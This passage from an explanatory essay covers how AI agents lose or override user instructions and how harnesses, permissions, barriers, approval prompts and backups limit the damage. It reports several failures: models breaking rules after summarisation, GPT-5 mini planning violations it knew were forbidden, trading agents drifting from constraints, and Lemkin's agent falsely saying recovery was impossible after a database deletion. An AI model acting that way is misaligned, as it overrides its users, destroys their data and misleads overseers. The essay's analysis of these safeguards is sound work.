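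Another way to keep the user's words in the context is to delete other material instead. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) describe a harness that never summarises. The agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action and names the exploration that each action relied on. When the context gets too long, a fixed program removes old material in order, beginning with finished actions, whose effects are already saved in files. It removes search results before smaller tool outputs, and removes whole stretches of work only if that doesn't free enough space. It never removes the system message or anything the user wrote.

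With this method, a single agent session worked through 89 tasks and 80 million tokens, and Semenov and Dorofeev report no measurable loss of accuracy compared with doing each task in a fresh session. An agent can finish a task by breaking a rule, so this result doesn't establish that the agent followed its instructions. But the method does, by design, prevent summaries from dropping or rewording a user's instructions.

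However, this harness protects rules according to who wrote them. In Gamage's experiment, the model used a tool to read the rules from a file, so this harness would treat them as tool output, which it can delete. Only the agent's own description of what it had learned would remain, and the harness could later remove that too. The method also depends on accurate labels. If the agent doesn't label an action as relying on an earlier finding, the harness may delete the finding while the agent still needs it.

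The remaining drawback is that frequent small deletions can cost more money than occasional summaries, as Semenov and Dorofeev acknowledge. Companies that run models charge less for text they have recently processed, as long as the beginning of the request stays the same. Removing something from the middle forces the server to process everything after it again.

### What agent products preserve

Several products already protect some instructions, but usually because of where they appear, not what they say. According to Chen, Microsoft's Agent Framework keeps the system message through compaction. LangMem, a memory library from the makers of LangGraph, did not protect Chen's rules when they were part of the conversation. After its standard summariser ran, DeepSeek broke them in 95 per cent of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70 per cent. An option in Microsoft's older AutoGen framework keeps only the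 most recent messages, so it always dropped the rule, and DeepSeek broke it every time. One method Chen compared, which kept the oldest message along with the newest, produced no violations.

In 2026, Anthropic's manual for Claude Code stated that the program rereads the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, from disk after compaction, and that an instruction that disappears was probably given only in conversation. It warned that long instruction files reduce compliance and that the model may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. It described the file as context rather than enforced configuration, and recommended a separate mechanism for blocking an action regardless of what the model decides.

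A user of such a product can protect a rule by putting it in the right file, much as a careful worker writes down an instruction instead of relying on memory. But people tend to give temporary rules in the chat, and a rule such as a freeze that lasts until Monday hardly seems to belong in a permanent file. Users may therefore leave out the rules that most need protection.

### When the agent overrides the rule

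Restating a rule works best when the agent doesn't have it. It can also bring a rule the agent has but isn't using closer to the decision. An agent that overrides a rule already has it and has taken it into account. When GPT-5 mini planned its violations in the experiments by Saebo and colleagues, the constraint was already in its system message, so another copy would have added no information.

Telling an agent which goal comes first might work better than repeating the constraint. In the trading simulation by Arike and colleagues, agents drifted much less once the system message told them to ignore emissions completely, which settled the conflict between their goals. Similarly, a manager whose staff knowingly cut corners is unlikely to achieve much by repeating the procedure, but she can say which goal comes first, or change a procedure that makes the job impossible, like the rule that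 stopped railway shunters from coupling certain wagons. None of this guarantees obedience, and it may be hard to tell in advance which kind of failure to expect from an agent.

### Barriers

A barrier works regardless of the reason for the error. For example, some cash machines return the card before the money, so customers have to take the card to get their cash. In medicine, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a barrier in a hospital's ordering software, an alert that made it very hard to prescribe two drugs that interact dangerously. Doctors dropped the order after 57 per cent of these alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the software could not recognise exceptions and had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

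Replit's separation of test and live databases is a barrier of this kind. If the agent has no password for the live database, it cannot delete a live table, whether it has lost the freeze instruction, missed it, misread it or decided to ignore it. The barrier uses no tokens and cannot weaken over time. But it covers only what someone thought to block, and somebody eventually has to move finished work from the test database to the live one.

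Yue had asked only for suggestions, so her agent needed permission to read her mail but would not need permission to delete it until it began tidying the inbox. The same was true in the re-created experiment, where none of the 30 sessions could have ended in a deletion if the harness had withheld the deletion tool until the user approved a list of emails. Matching permissions to the current stage of a job can therefore enforce an instruction like Yue's without relying on the agent to remember it.

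When an agent does need a dangerous tool, the harness can ask a person to approve each use. The user then has to remember the rule, and their attention is limited too. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts, often because so many were irrelevant. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. That doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests, since if one request in 200 breaks a rule, a careful user will still approve 99.5 per cent. But somebody who has approved 150 harmless commands in a row is not well prepared to notice a harmful one. If the harness asked only about actions that are hard to undo, requests would be rare enough for users to pay attention to them.

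Working backups limit the damage when everything else fails. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, made a slip and ran a command to clear a database directory on the main server instead of a secondary one. The company then discovered that its regular backups had been failing unnoticed. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier. Lemkin's agent told him that no recovery was possible, but Replit's rollback function worked. In both cases, practising a restoration beforehand would have shown the users what they could rely on.
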